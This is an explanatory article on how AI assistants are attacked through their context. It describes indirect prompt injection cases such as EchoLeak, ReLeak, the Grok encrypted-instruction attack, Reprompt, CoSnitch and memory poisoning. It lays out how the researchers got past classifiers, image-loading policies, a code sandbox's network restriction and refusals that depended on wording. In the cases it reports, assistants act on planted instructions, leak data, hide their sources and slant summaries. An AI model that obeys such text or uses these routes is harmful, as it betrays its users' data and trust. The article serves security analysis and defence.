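# Attacks that steal an AI assistant's context or use it to manipulate people

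## What an assistant's context contains and who can influence it

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which produces text one piece at a time based on the text before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude began by answering questions, and many can now also search the web, read a user's mail and files, and act through other programs. The model's context is everything it receives when it produces a reply or an action: instructions, conversation, stored memories, documents, the output of other programs and, on some devices, sound and pictures from sensors.

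The context often holds private information. An outsider may try to get this information to someone who should not have it, which is called context theft. The context also determines what the assistant does next, so an outsider who can add to it may be able to change what the assistant or the user does for the outsider's own purposes. This second kind of attack is called behavioural manipulation.

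### What enters the context

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that records its source. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application and typically describe the assistant's job. Either a system message or a developer message also lists the tools (programs the assistant can call), with some documentation for each. User messages come from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's earlier output, and tool messages contain whatever a program returned, such as a web page or the contents of a mailbox.

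This scheme has no separate role for stored memories or retrieved documents, so an application has to put them inside one of the existing roles. The user role also serves as a catch-all for supplied data.

The context grows while the assistant works. To use a tool, the model generates a message addressed to it. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again with the longer conversation. This repeats until the model ends its turn. A one-line request can therefore produce many pages of context, most of which the user neither wrote nor read. Users may not know that developer or system messages exist. In a very long conversation, ChatGPT drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part.

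### Why it all reaches the model as one sequence

Software converts the messages into tokens (words, pieces of words, or chunks of image and sound) and joins them into a single sequence. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the earlier ones:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The model conditions its output on all the tokens in its context, whether they come from the developer's instructions or a stranger's email. Markers show where each message starts and ends, and training teaches the model to give messages different weight depending on their role. But the stranger's words go through the same computation as the developer's, and no separate mechanism inside the model keeps the stranger's words from acting as instructions.

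Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, attributes the weakness to this joining. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a model follows instructions in whatever text reaches it and cannot reliably judge their importance by where they came from.

A language model does not separate instructions from the text it is given to process. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model processes that line as more text to continue from. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this makes the usual comparison with SQL injection misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.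 Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the user's input so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges.

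Developers can train the model to rank its sources. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, followed by system, developer and user messages, and then default guidelines. Tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. A model that followed this ranking would treat an instruction inside an email only as information about the email. Training makes the model tend to follow the ranking but does not guarantee it, and OpenAI notes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document that sets out the ranking.

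Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, someone plants instructions in content the assistant will read, such as a web page or email, so that the assistant acts on them. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications they had built.

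### An inbox with one hostile message

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread mail. The assistant has tools for reading mail, sending mail and opening web pages. It retrieves twenty messages, including tax documents from the user's accountant and quotes from two roofing firms. One message contains instructions for the assistant, perhaps in white type on a white background so that the user won't see them. The application adds all twenty messages to the context and calls the model again. The context now holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and an outsider's instructions. This is a zero-click attack because the user did nothing except use the assistant normally.

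The planted paragraph doesn't have to look like a command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the trickery con artists use on people. OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It includes a list of action items and an assurance that the assistant is already authorized to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked the assistant to read the day's mail and check every source on a new employee process.

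If the outsider wants private mail, the model may act on the planted paragraph by finding the tax documents and forwarding them to the outsider's address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a nearly identical hypothetical case. The send-mail tool is the exit channel here, the route by which stolen information leaves. Willison lists less noticeable channels, such as a web request, an image that loads from the attacker's server or a link that the user clicks, each of which can carry stolen text in the web address.

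The assistant may instead take an action the user didn't ask for. OpenAI trained a model to find attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. In one attack the model found, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across a planted email that made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. The attack was possible on that version of the agent, but this was an internal test, so we can't tell from it whether anyone has tried the attack on a real user.

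An attack can also slant the summary itself. Suppose one of the roofing firms planted the paragraph, and it makes the assistant leave out the rival's lower quote. The user reads a fluent summary and hires the more expensive firm. Greshake and colleagues listed both false summaries of other people's emails and the hiding of chosen emails from the user as threats. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a blunter version, in which hidden text in an email added a fake security alert to Gemini's summary. In such cases, the attacker uses the assistant to target the user. A slanted summary is probably the hardest of these outcomes to notice, because every email is still in its place and the activity log shows only what the user requested. The user could catch it by reading the original emails, but people use summaries to avoid doing that.

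### Where an attacker can stand

The easiest way to influence an assistant is to write content that it will read. Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver such content: a web page pushed up the search rankings so that the assistant retrieves it, an email sent to the user, an image with text inside it, or a passage that the user copies from a website and pastes into the chat. Pasting complicates any ranking of sources, because the text arrives inside the user's message and may pass for the user's own words. The *Model Spec* gives an example in which a user pastes an article on productivity, and its postscript asks the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. The approved response is to help with the article, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it.

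A tool's supplier usually writes its documentation, which reaches the model in a system or developer message and so may carry more authority than a web page would. The supplier also controls every result the tool returns and receives whatever the assistant sends to it, so data can leave through the tool call itself. Willison worries that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools, encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can then vouch for the whole set. Even an honest supplier's tool may return hostile text, as the mail tool does in the inbox example.

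Some assistants deal directly with people other than their user or owner. OpenAI compares them to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. A customer may claim that a refund never arrived, or threaten harm unless they get one. The other party in a conversation sees each reply and can try again with a different story, while the author of a web page may never learn how the assistant responded.

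The operator, the business that runs the assistant, can write almost anything into the context. Developers who build on OpenAI's models may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced. Much of this steering is ordinary business practice. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other stores, and OpenAI treats following that instruction as correct. But the user may never see the instruction, and OpenAI acknowledges that the developer's goals and the user's may not align. An operator could slant a summary through its own instructions, without planting anything in an email.

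Two other threats do not depend on the model's judgement, so training it to ignore planted instructions does not protect against them. Malicious software on the user's device, such as a rogue browser extension, can copy the conversation from the screen or change what the user types. Someone observing network traffic, such as the operator of a wireless network, usually sees only encrypted data and cannot add to the context, though the size and timing of the data may hint at its content.

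### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Willison attributes the danger of theft by planted instructions to a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send that data out. He calls this the lethal trifecta and advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

The inbox assistant meets all three conditions. So do many assistants that seem more limited, because private data is a broad category. Willison (2026) counts an assistant's stored memories of past conversations as private data. The user may also supply the data after the attack begins. In one test by Greshake and colleagues, planted instructions led Bing Chat to make small talk about the user's work until the user, played by the researchers, gave a name. Bing Chat then offered a link containing a scrambled form of that name.

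The other two outcomes in the inbox need less:

| Outcome | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mail goes to an outsider | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| The assistant takes an unrequested action | Not needed | Needed | Only if the action itself reaches outside |
| The summary misleads the user | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |

Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) concedes that his three conditions cover only data theft and leave out other, nastier risks for assistants with tools, including unrequested actions. Willison welcomed Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a design rule that builds on his conditions and adds the ability to change state, such as by altering a file, a setting or an account. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, but Willison soon pointed out that this pair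 can do harm without any private data. For example, an attacker could get the assistant to delete a user's files.

OpenAI's framing is looser and covers more. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For theft the sink is a web request or an email, and for an unrequested action it is the tool that performs the action. A slanted summary fits this framing only if the reply to the user counts as a sink, and no designer can remove the reply. Taking away the inbox assistant's ability to send mail and open web pages would block the obvious ways to steal the tax documents, but the roofing firm's paragraph would still slant the summary.

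### Which flows of information are improper

Users sometimes want an assistant to forward tax documents, so deciding whether a transfer is theft or help requires a standard. Much of the research on assistants and privacy takes that standard from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that older accounts treated privacy as a matter of access and control, with information either public or private.

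Five elements describe an information flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transmission, such as confidentiality or consent. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) gives the example of a patient who tells a doctor about a health problem. The patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, and the condition is confidentiality. If the patient tells a friend instead, the condition may become reciprocity, since friends expect to hear about each other's troubles. Changing any one element creates a different flow, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) concludes that someone must then ask again whether the flow is justified.

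In the inbox example, a proper flow is the assistant sending the user's income records to the accountant, at the user's request and in confidence, for a tax return. Sending the same records to the stranger who planted the paragraph would be improper. The recipient is different, and the conditions of the first flow no longer hold, because the user never agreed and the stranger owes no confidentiality. Under the rule in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024), a flow is appropriate if no norm explicitly forbids it and at least one norm allows it, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough to justify a disclosure by an assistant.

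The standard also covers leaks that involve no attacker. An assistant that attached a medical letter to the tax records would be sending the wrong type of information, even if the recipient was right. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds test cases that specify which information the assistant may and may not share for each task. The information in an inbox is also rarely about the user alone. A friend who wrote about an illness has an interest in where that email goes, regardless of what the user has agreed to.

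Contextual integrity is less useful for judging manipulation. When the assistant leaves the cheaper roofing quote out of its summary, the user loses money even though no private information has reached anyone who should not have it. Judging that loss requires a different test, such as whether the user would have chosen the same firm after reading both emails.

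## Researchers' demonstrations against commercial assistants

Security researchers have tried attacks like the one in the inbox example on commercial assistants. Such an attack has four steps: the planted content reaches the assistant's context, the assistant acts on it, the assistant collects data, and then the data leaves or the reply misleads the user. Blocking any step stops the attack, and developers have put safeguards at several. In the published cases, researchers explain in some detail how they got past those safeguards.

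### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for people who use Microsoft's office software at work. When an employee asks it something, it searches the employee's mail, files, Teams chats and internal sites, and adds what it finds to the context. Outsiders can't talk to Copilot, but they can get text into its context by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, stole data this way with a single email.

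The employee did not have to open the message, but Copilot did have to retrieve it, and that depended on what the employee asked. Ravia's explanation assumes a common design for such searches. Software turns each passage of text into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers most resemble those of the question. The usual measure of resemblance between two lists, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

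cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and lower values mean the software treats the texts as less alike. A short email resembles only a few possible questions. To resemble many, the researchers' email was long, so that such a system would split it into pieces, and it put the instructions under a series of headings about ordinary office matters such as leave. Copilot then retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics.

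The researchers had considered a subtler method, scrambling some of the characters in each copy of the instructions. With one of OpenAI's models for producing these lists of numbers, a text and its scrambled copy could have a similarity as low as 0.7, less than that of two phrases about unrelated subjects. The researchers expected a language model to understand both versions anyway, but they dropped the idea because they did not know which model Copilot's search used. Ravia gives no retrieval rate for the method they chose, so outsiders cannot tell how many emails an attacker would have needed.

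Microsoft's safeguard at the next step was a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which screened incoming content for planted instructions before the model received it. The email got past the classifier because the researchers had addressed it to the employee and never mentioned an assistant or AI. Business email is full of requests, so a classifier that blocked every message containing one would make Copilot useless for reading mail. Ravia adds that good collections of real planted instructions, which developers need to train a classifier, are scarce.

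The instructions had the model pick out the most sensitive item in its context, so the attacker did not need to know what the employee's files contained. The attack could reach the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved, and details the application had loaded beforehand, such as names. That could include a great deal of private business information, but not everything in the employee's account. Copilot normally cites the documents it has used, but the researchers got it to leave their email out of the citations.

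Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for this kind of attack, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The idea is that a defence could look for the violation even when the email looks harmless.

### The limit on image loading

The researchers needed several attempts to get the data out. They planned to use one of the channels that Willison lists, a link with the stolen text in its web address. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but only if they were written in the most common notation, so a link in a less common one got through. The employee still had to click that link, so the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of a picture, which a browser loads automatically.

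The browser blocked the picture because Copilot's content security policy did not allow images from the attacker's server. A website can send the browser such a policy to list the places from which it may load images and other material. Microsoft's policy for Copilot allowed a few dozen addresses, most of them its own.

The policy controls only the requests that the browser makes, not what an approved server does after receiving one. The researchers went through the approved addresses and found a SharePoint service that would fetch outside content for a visitor. The browser contacted SharePoint, which the policy allowed, and SharePoint contacted the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. This worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A similar service in Microsoft Teams required no invitation, so the attack could run from email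 to theft without the employee's help.

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that used a different relay. It targeted the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot and began when the user clicked a prepared link. Copilot treated text in the link as a request and searched for data such as emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, a timing flaw let the browser act on an image tag while Copilot's reply was still arriving. The image's address pointed to Bing's "Search by Image" feature, which the policy allowed, and Bing then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the data.

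### ReLeak

The EchoLeak team returned to Copilot after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reported three more zero-click ways to steal data from Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts.

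The attack again started with an email that the employee did not have to open. When Copilot read the email during a normal request, it could follow the instructions in it without asking the employee for approval. It could look up emails, documents and financial information that the employee had permission to see, and send them out.

Microsoft's screening for planted instructions was still in place, and it failed again. The researchers found that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same request when they presented it as a "routine business requirement" for finishing the employee's task. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the team's explanation that Copilot treated the retrieved text as having authority over its actions. The finding fits EchoLeak, where the email read like a note to staff, and OpenAI's observation that effective attacks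 increasingly resemble social engineering. It also suggests that Copilot's refusals depended on wording, since the harmful action was the same in both versions. The comparison does not include a success rate for the disguised version.

The three flaws differ in how the data left:

- Copilot put the stolen text in the address of an image, and a Microsoft service fetched that address. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name the service as Bing. TechRadar names Teams, which was the relay in EchoLeak, so Bing is probably right.
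- Copilot created a file containing the address. Microsoft's background software processed the file after Copilot saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint, and visited the address while doing so. The researchers managed this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico notes that the data could leave after the chat had ended.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly. Copilot can write and run code in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the rest of the system. Microsoft's documentation stated that this sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. As TechRadar describes it, settings inside the sandbox told programs to send their traffic through an intermediary, and the researchers had Copilot remove those settings and connect to the internet without it.

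Copilot already limited image loading when EchoLeak succeeded. Ravia's report reproduces the policy that the researchers had to get around in 2025, which contradicts TechRadar's report that Microsoft introduced the limit after EchoLeak. The limit stopped the browser from contacting the attacker directly, but Bing gave the researchers another relay through an approved service. The file and the sandbox did not depend on the browser loading an image, so a stricter list of approved addresses would not have stopped them.

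Bing and the file-processing software normally fetch addresses, and the mistake was letting them fetch one that an outsider had influenced. The sandbox flaw was of a different kind, because the restriction relied on settings that the restricted program could change.

Each of the three routes worked on its own, though the researchers did not combine all three in one attack. If a developer closes only one, an attacker can still use the other two. Closing every route gets harder as an assistant gains features, because useful abilities such as creating files and running code can also be used to send messages, though they were not designed for it.

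### Encrypted instructions in Grok

Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak*, written by Rony Utevsky and published on 20 August 2026, describes an attack on xAI's assistant, Grok. The attack used encryption to hide its instructions from content filters, which can only screen what they can read.

The user asked Grok to summarise a web page containing planted content. The page held encrypted instructions, the material needed to work out the key, and directions for decrypting them. This was enough to recover the instructions, but filters of this kind only classify text as it appears and do not decrypt it.

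Researchers had previously disguised instructions with simple codes, such as swapping letters or writing text in base64, a standard way to represent data as ordinary characters. A language model can often read these without running a program. It cannot read text encrypted with AES-256, a strong and widely used encryption method, so Grok had to run a decryption program in its sandbox. The attacker's instructions then appeared in the context as the output of code that Grok had just run.

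Adversa AI argues that Grok followed the instructions because it trusted its sandbox's output more than web page text. Under OpenAI's published ranking for its own models, neither source would have any authority by default. Adversa AI's explanation fits what Grok did, but an outside tester cannot observe how the model weighs its sources.

Grok collected the user's chat history and other personal information. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the decrypted instructions had Grok construct another decryption key, but the "key" consisted of the user's data, and Grok sent it to a web address that the attacker controlled. The user had only asked for a summary and saw no warning.

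Adversa AI also used the encryption method on Google's Gemini, but to get around its safety rules rather than to steal from a user. The person typing supplied the encrypted text, and Gemini produced content that it normally refuses to write. The success rate against Gemini fell sharply between June and August.

### Attacks that start from a link

Some of the other demonstrations needed one click on a link. They are less dangerous than EchoLeak but still easy to set up, since the link can lead to a genuine Microsoft address. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes one that Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot. A web address for Copilot can include a question, which Copilot treats as if the user had typed it. The attacker's question therefore has the user's authority, so ranking users above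 web pages would not protect against it.

Copilot had safeguards against leaking data, but they applied only to the first request. The researchers got past them by having Copilot carry out each action twice. They then had Copilot fetch further instructions from their server, which could choose each new question based on the previous answer. If the answers suggested that the victim worked in a particular industry, for example, the server could ask for more sensitive details about that work. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Examining the original link later would not reveal what the attacker had taken, because the server sent the follow-up questions separately.

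Varonis found another attack of this kind, CoSnitch, by questioning Copilot about its refusals. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Copilot explained why it was declining each request, and the researchers used the explanations to map its safeguards. They eventually produced a link that ran a prompt as soon as someone clicked it. The prompt could access what the victim had told Copilot and, if the victim had connected services such as Gmail and Google Drive, the mail and files in them.

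CoSnitch included a second attack method that needed no prepared link. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, the page could write instructions into Copilot's persistent memory, which keeps information from one session for use in later ones. This technique is called memory poisoning. Changing the password or signing out everywhere did not remove the instructions, because they were stored in the memory and did not depend on the attacker's access to the account.

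In an attack called ZombieAgent, the attacker gave ChatGPT a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. ChatGPT then spelled out the stolen text by requesting the address for each character in turn. No single address contained private data, and ChatGPT added nothing to them, so a safeguard that checks for such additions would not flag any of the requests.

### When the user is the target

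An attacker who wants to deceive the user needs no exit channel, as in the roofing example. In an attack that a May 2026 report named ChatGPhish, the user asks an assistant to summarise a page, and the page makes the assistant present the attacker's content as its own. The name refers to phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts.

The planted content reaches the model the same way as in the Grok attack, as part of the page it reads. But here, any gain for the attacker comes from what the user does after reading the summary. The fake security alert that Figueroa demonstrated in Gemini's email summaries also relied on the user's response.

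A user who visited the page directly could at least judge the site and its author, but a summary presents the attacker's claim as the assistant's own, next to accurate sentences about the rest of the page. The limits on links and images in Copilot's replies would help if the attacker's content relied on a link, but they would not stop a false statement or a telephone number.

### Repairs

Microsoft and xAI responded differently to reports of attacks. Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025 and withheld the details until the company had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Adversa AI told xAI about the Grok attack in June 2026 and could still reproduce it on 19 August. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported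 the next day that Grok was still leaking data.

| Attack | Made public | Developer's response | Real exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | 11 June 2025 | Microsoft fixed it before publication | Microsoft found no affected customers |
| SearchLeak | 15 June 2026 | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers | No reports |
| Grok, encrypted instructions | 20 August 2026 | xAI had not fixed it at publication | SC Media mentions none |
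| ReLeak, code sandbox | 3 December 2026 | Microsoft fixed it on 17 September | Cato knew of none |
| ReLeak, generated files | 3 December 2026 | Microsoft fixed it on 11 November | Cato knew of none |
| ReLeak, image address | 3 December 2026 | Microsoft fixed it on 15 November | Cato knew of none |

Microsoft also fixed the flaws behind the two link attacks on Copilot, Reprompt and CoSnitch. Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December 2025.

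According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft received the three ReLeak reports between 29 July and 20 August. It therefore took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox and roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to fix each of the other two flaws. EchoLeak may have taken up to five months. These assistants run on the developer's servers, so a repair can reach every customer at once. Customers could do little in the meantime, and Ravia writes that no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented EchoLeak.

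The ReLeak researchers complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Ars Technica makes a broader criticism, comparing the industry's safeguards to a barrier put up on a dangerous bend when the road should have been reshaped. The Copilot cases support at least part of this criticism. Three times in the eighteen months from EchoLeak to ReLeak, researchers found a Microsoft service that would pass data to an outside server. Each time, planted text or a prepared link was enough to make Copilot use that service. Microsoft closed those routes, but the model continued to treat retrieved text as instructions.

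Whether Copilot has become harder to attack is less clear. Aim Security's co-founder told Fortune (2025) that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned before it found EchoLeak. The ReLeak team already knew the product and had AI agents to test prompts, so even if it worked faster, that would not mean the safeguards had weakened.

### How far to trust a demonstration

These attacks ran on commercial products with their safeguards switched on, so they are good evidence that such theft was possible. Microsoft provided some confirmation by publishing an entry for the ReLeak sandbox flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 8.6 out of 10. When the ReLeak report came out, the other two flaws had reserved numbers in the catalogue but no public description, so outsiders had less information to check them against. Adversa AI withheld the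 working text of its attack on Grok, which is responsible but makes the result harder for others to repeat.

Readers cannot estimate an attack's probability of success from a successful demonstration unless they know how many versions the researchers tried and how often the final one worked. The ReLeak team generated and tested many prompts automatically, and the business-requirement wording became public because it succeeded. That wording might fail against another assistant, or against Copilot a month later.

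Copilot's appearance in most of these cases is a poor reason to rank it below its competitors. Its many business customers make it an attractive subject, two teams account for nearly all of the published Copilot attacks described here, and researchers rarely publish a report about an assistant that resisted them. Products from other companies have the same weakness. In a post with the same title as Ravia's report, Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Researchers have also reported a zero-click leak in Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software, and have used planted text to operate smart-home devices through Gemini.

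Most of those who found these attacks sell protection against them. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's own guardrails, and both Cato Networks and Adversa AI sell security products for AI agents. This gives them a reason to choose alarming examples and to claim that their findings are new. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on this kind of application that criminals could have used, but by Willison's description it is another case of a familiar problem. The commercial interest casts less doubt on the technical facts, because Microsoft had the means to dispute them and instead changed its product.

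Some of the statements that nobody exploited these flaws are stronger than others. Microsoft can inspect its own servers, so its assurance about EchoLeak carries more weight than Cato's remark that it was not aware of any affected customers. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* likewise says only that there had been no reports of attackers using SearchLeak. Victims would have had trouble noticing, because EchoLeak could keep its email out of Copilot's citations, and the questions in the Reprompt attack never appeared in the link the victim clicked.

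The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) concludes that private disclosure and repair prevented harm. This is plausible for the period after the repair. For the months before it, the conclusion depends on whether Microsoft could recognise the attack in its records, even though its classifier had let the attack email through.

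## Attacks observed in ordinary use

Researchers have searched email traffic, browser extensions, web archives and a code-sharing site to learn how often people outside research use these methods, since demonstrations don't measure this. Most of these searches count attempts, because researchers can find a planted instruction but rarely learn whether an assistant followed it or whether a user lost anything.

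### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which is a link that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The Reprompt attack on Copilot used the same kind of link, and ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok accept them too.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were adding a second request to these prompts. Besides asking for a summary of the page, the prompt asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. An assistant that complied would store this request alongside the user's real preferences and could use it weeks later. Microsoft calls this form of memory poisoning AI Recommendation Poisoning.

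The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples asked the assistant to treat the company as a source worth citing, and the most aggressive prompts told it to store whole passages of advertising copy. This took little skill because a free software package called CiteMET supplies ready-made code for the buttons. The makers of such tools advertise them as a way to get a website cited more often in AI answers.

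Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request or whether anyone decided differently as a result, which experiments on people could test. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large cloud contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The company also notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred when tested.

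It is hard to estimate the total number of these buttons from the figure of 50, because it counts different wordings, and one wording could be used on thousands of pages. The count also excludes any button whose link nobody emailed. Microsoft published search queries for companies to find these links in their own mail, and the queries rely on words such as "remember", "trusted" and "cite". If the researchers found their examples in a similar way, they would have missed prompts that made the same request in other words.

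Someone who asks for a summary has not agreed to change the advice they receive next month, though some people might call this ordinary marketing because the visitor does get the summary. The visitor can also read the whole prompt by holding the pointer over the link, but few people inspect a link before clicking. As in the Reprompt attack, the assistant receives the request with the user's authority.

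### Extensions that copy conversations

A malicious browser extension can steal conversations without deceiving the model. Extensions are programs that add features to a browser, and many have permission to read every page the user opens.

The Hacker News describes two extensions that the security company OX Security found in the Chrome Web Store, one with 600,000 users and the other with 300,000. Both offered a sidebar for chatting with AI models and imitated a legitimate product, and Google had given one of them a "Featured" badge. The extensions asked for consent to collect anonymous usage data. They then copied the user's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs, and sent them to the operators' servers every 30 minutes.

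Microsoft published its own investigation of these extensions in March 2026. It took its figure of about 900,000 installs from outside reporting, but its security software also recorded activity in more than 20,000 organisations. Users could decline the data collection at first, but later updates switched it back on. Microsoft also saw browsers with built-in AI agents download the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

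Neither figure counts stolen conversations. Some people who installed the extensions may never have used ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser, and an organisation could be included in Microsoft's total because of a few employees. OX Security refers to the theft of complete conversations, while Microsoft refers to excerpts. Still, this is firmer evidence of theft than a count of planted prompts, because the code copied chats whenever it ran, without relying on a model to follow malicious instructions.

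Cyber Security News' *PromptSnatcher Ad Blocker Extensions Steal AI Chats From ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* describes another pair of extensions, which analysts at MalExt Sentry uncovered in August 2026. About 90,000 people had installed them as ad blockers, and they did block ads, using genuine public blocklists. They also replaced the browser functions that a web page uses to send and receive data, so every message to or from an assistant passed through their code. They saved up to 10,000 characters of each prompt and 30,000 of each response, and recorded which model the user had chosen and whether they had a paid subscription.

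PromptSnatcher covered eight assistants. The operators could add another from their own server without updating the extension, and had added Meta AI this way. The extension's code did not list Meta AI, so a reviewer who read the code before approving it would not have seen every target. The operators declared that the Firefox versions collected no data, although the code worked the same way as in the Chrome versions.

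Other extensions disclose that they collect chats. Secure Annex, which analyses extensions, found that the extension from the web traffic measurement company Similarweb had been able to monitor AI conversations since May 2025. It has about a million users. According to The Hacker News, Similarweb's privacy policy of December 2025 covers prompts, uploaded files and the assistant's answers. In the policy, the company acknowledges that it may collect sensitive data by accident and promises to remove identifying details where possible. Secure Annex reported the same behaviour in Stayfocusd, an extension with 600,000 users.

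Disclosure matters under contextual integrity because consent is one of the conditions that can make a flow of information proper. Users who accepted Similarweb's terms gave some consent, unlike PromptSnatcher's users. That consent is weak, because people seldom read such terms and may not expect a traffic-measuring tool to collect their chats. It also doesn't cover a colleague whose letter a user pastes into ChatGPT.

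### Planted instructions on web pages

Most counts of indirect prompt injection come from public web pages, because anyone can search them. In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. The researchers searched for phrases common in planted instructions. Most of the matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the researchers used Gemini to assess whether the text fitted the rest of the page, then had people check the results.

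Some of the remaining prompts were jokes hidden by site owners, such as an instruction to tweet like a bird. Others asked assistants to add useful context to their summaries, or to promote the owner's business over its competitors. Some were meant to keep AI systems away, and one was designed to lure them to a second page that never finished loading. Google classed two kinds as malicious: attempts to steal data and attempts to destroy it. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* adds that some of the theft prompts asked the AI to collect credentials and email them to a given address.

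The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google found few advanced attacks and no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. Many of the pages looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The Common Crawl archive leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying, and Google reserved those platforms for a separate study.

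Two security companies described similar material in more alarming terms. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The report presents twelve cases from the company's own monitoring and concludes that attackers are actively using the technique as a weapon. Separately from the twelve, it describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it, hidden in different ways so that at least one might get through. The scammer did much more work than a prank requires and stood to make money from it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

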